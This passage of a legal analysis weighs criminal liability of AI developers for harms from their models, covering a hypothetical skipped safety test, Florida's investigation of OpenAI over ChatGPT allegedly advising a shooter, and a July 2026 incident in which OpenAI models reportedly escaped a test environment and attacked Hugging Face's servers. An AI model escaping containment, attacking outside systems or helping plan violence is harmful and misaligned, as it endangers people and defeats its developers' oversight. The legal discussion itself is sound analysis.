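Four people died at the station, so a prosecutor might consider charging Larkfield and its vice-president with involuntary manslaughter. SB 53 provides only civil penalties for breaking a framework, so skipping the test is not itself a crime. The prosecutor would have to prove a gross departure from reasonable care. In *Todesca*, a company's own manual helped convict it, but the offence there required only ordinary negligence.

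The case for a gross departure would be strongest if every comparable developer ran such a test, the danger was mass death, and Larkfield skipped the test just to launch three weeks earlier. It would be weaker if developers disagreed about whether the test worked. In the second version of the facts, where Larkfield followed a weak framework, a conviction would be very unlikely unless its managers knew the quiz was useless.

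To prove recklessness, the prosecutor would have to show that somebody consciously disregarded the risk. The framework proves that Larkfield understood the danger in general, but not that the vice-president knew this model was dangerous. He might not have known, partly because the test was not run. The prosecutor's case would be much stronger if he had read an email from a chemist warning that the previous model had nearly failed.

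The vice-president is senior enough for his recklessness to count as the company's under the Model Penal Code. Recklessness is harder to attribute to the company if the knowledge was divided, for example if the chemist knew that the last model had nearly failed, a project manager knew that nobody had tested the new one, and the vice-president knew neither. Under the Massachusetts rule, which requires one employee to have committed the crime, Larkfield might escape conviction because of its poor communication.

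The prosecution would probably fail on causation in any case. The 54 per cent chance that narrowly won Ellis her civil claim falls far short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The attacker's deliberate crime also came between the release and the deaths. In *Warner-Lambert*, the New York judges required a more direct connection than civil law does, even though the final cause there was a spark rather than a deliberate crime. A prosecutor could respond that Larkfield wrote in its framework that the test was meant to prevent this kind of attack, whereas Warner-Lambert's managers left no comparable written statement.

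### The investigation in Florida

State prosecutor Uthmeier has begun to examine some of these questions. On April 21, 2026, he announced a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI was responsible for the shooting at Florida State University. He said that ChatGPT had advised Ikner on weapons and ammunition, and on when and where more people would be on campus. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", and that it gave the police the account it believed was Ikner's.

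According to Gold, Uthmeier's office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats to harm themselves or others, and its policies for reporting possible crimes. He said that investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what or should have known what". What people knew could be relevant to recklessness, and what they should have known to criminal negligence. The documents could help answer both questions because they would show which dangers the company had told its staff to watch for. No criminal charge against OpenAI had been reported by late November 2026.

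Uthmeier has also said that if the chatbot were a person, it would face a charge as a principal in first-degree murder. That theory is much harder to prove than criminal negligence. A person who helps with a murder is generally guilty of it only if they meant to help. Because ChatGPT is not a person the state can charge, prosecutors would need to find someone at OpenAI who had that intention, and nothing reported about the investigation suggests that anyone did.

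Attorney General Uthmeier's September motion is part of the civil suit (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). In it, he called OpenAI "grossly negligent", according to TheBlaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026). The phrase resembles the criminal standard, but in a civil motion it is only an allegation, and he sought an order against the company, not a conviction.

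In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and has since subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) does not describe the investigation as criminal, and Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that a subpoena is not a finding that OpenAI broke any rule.

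If an incident like that one killed somebody, a prosecutor would not have to deal with a human attacker's decision to commit the crime. The case would center on the company's precautions for its own tests, and a framework that covered the risk of models escaping control would be direct evidence that the company had foreseen that risk. The prosecutor would still have to prove that someone at the company had grossly departed from reasonable care, and that better containment would have prevented the death.
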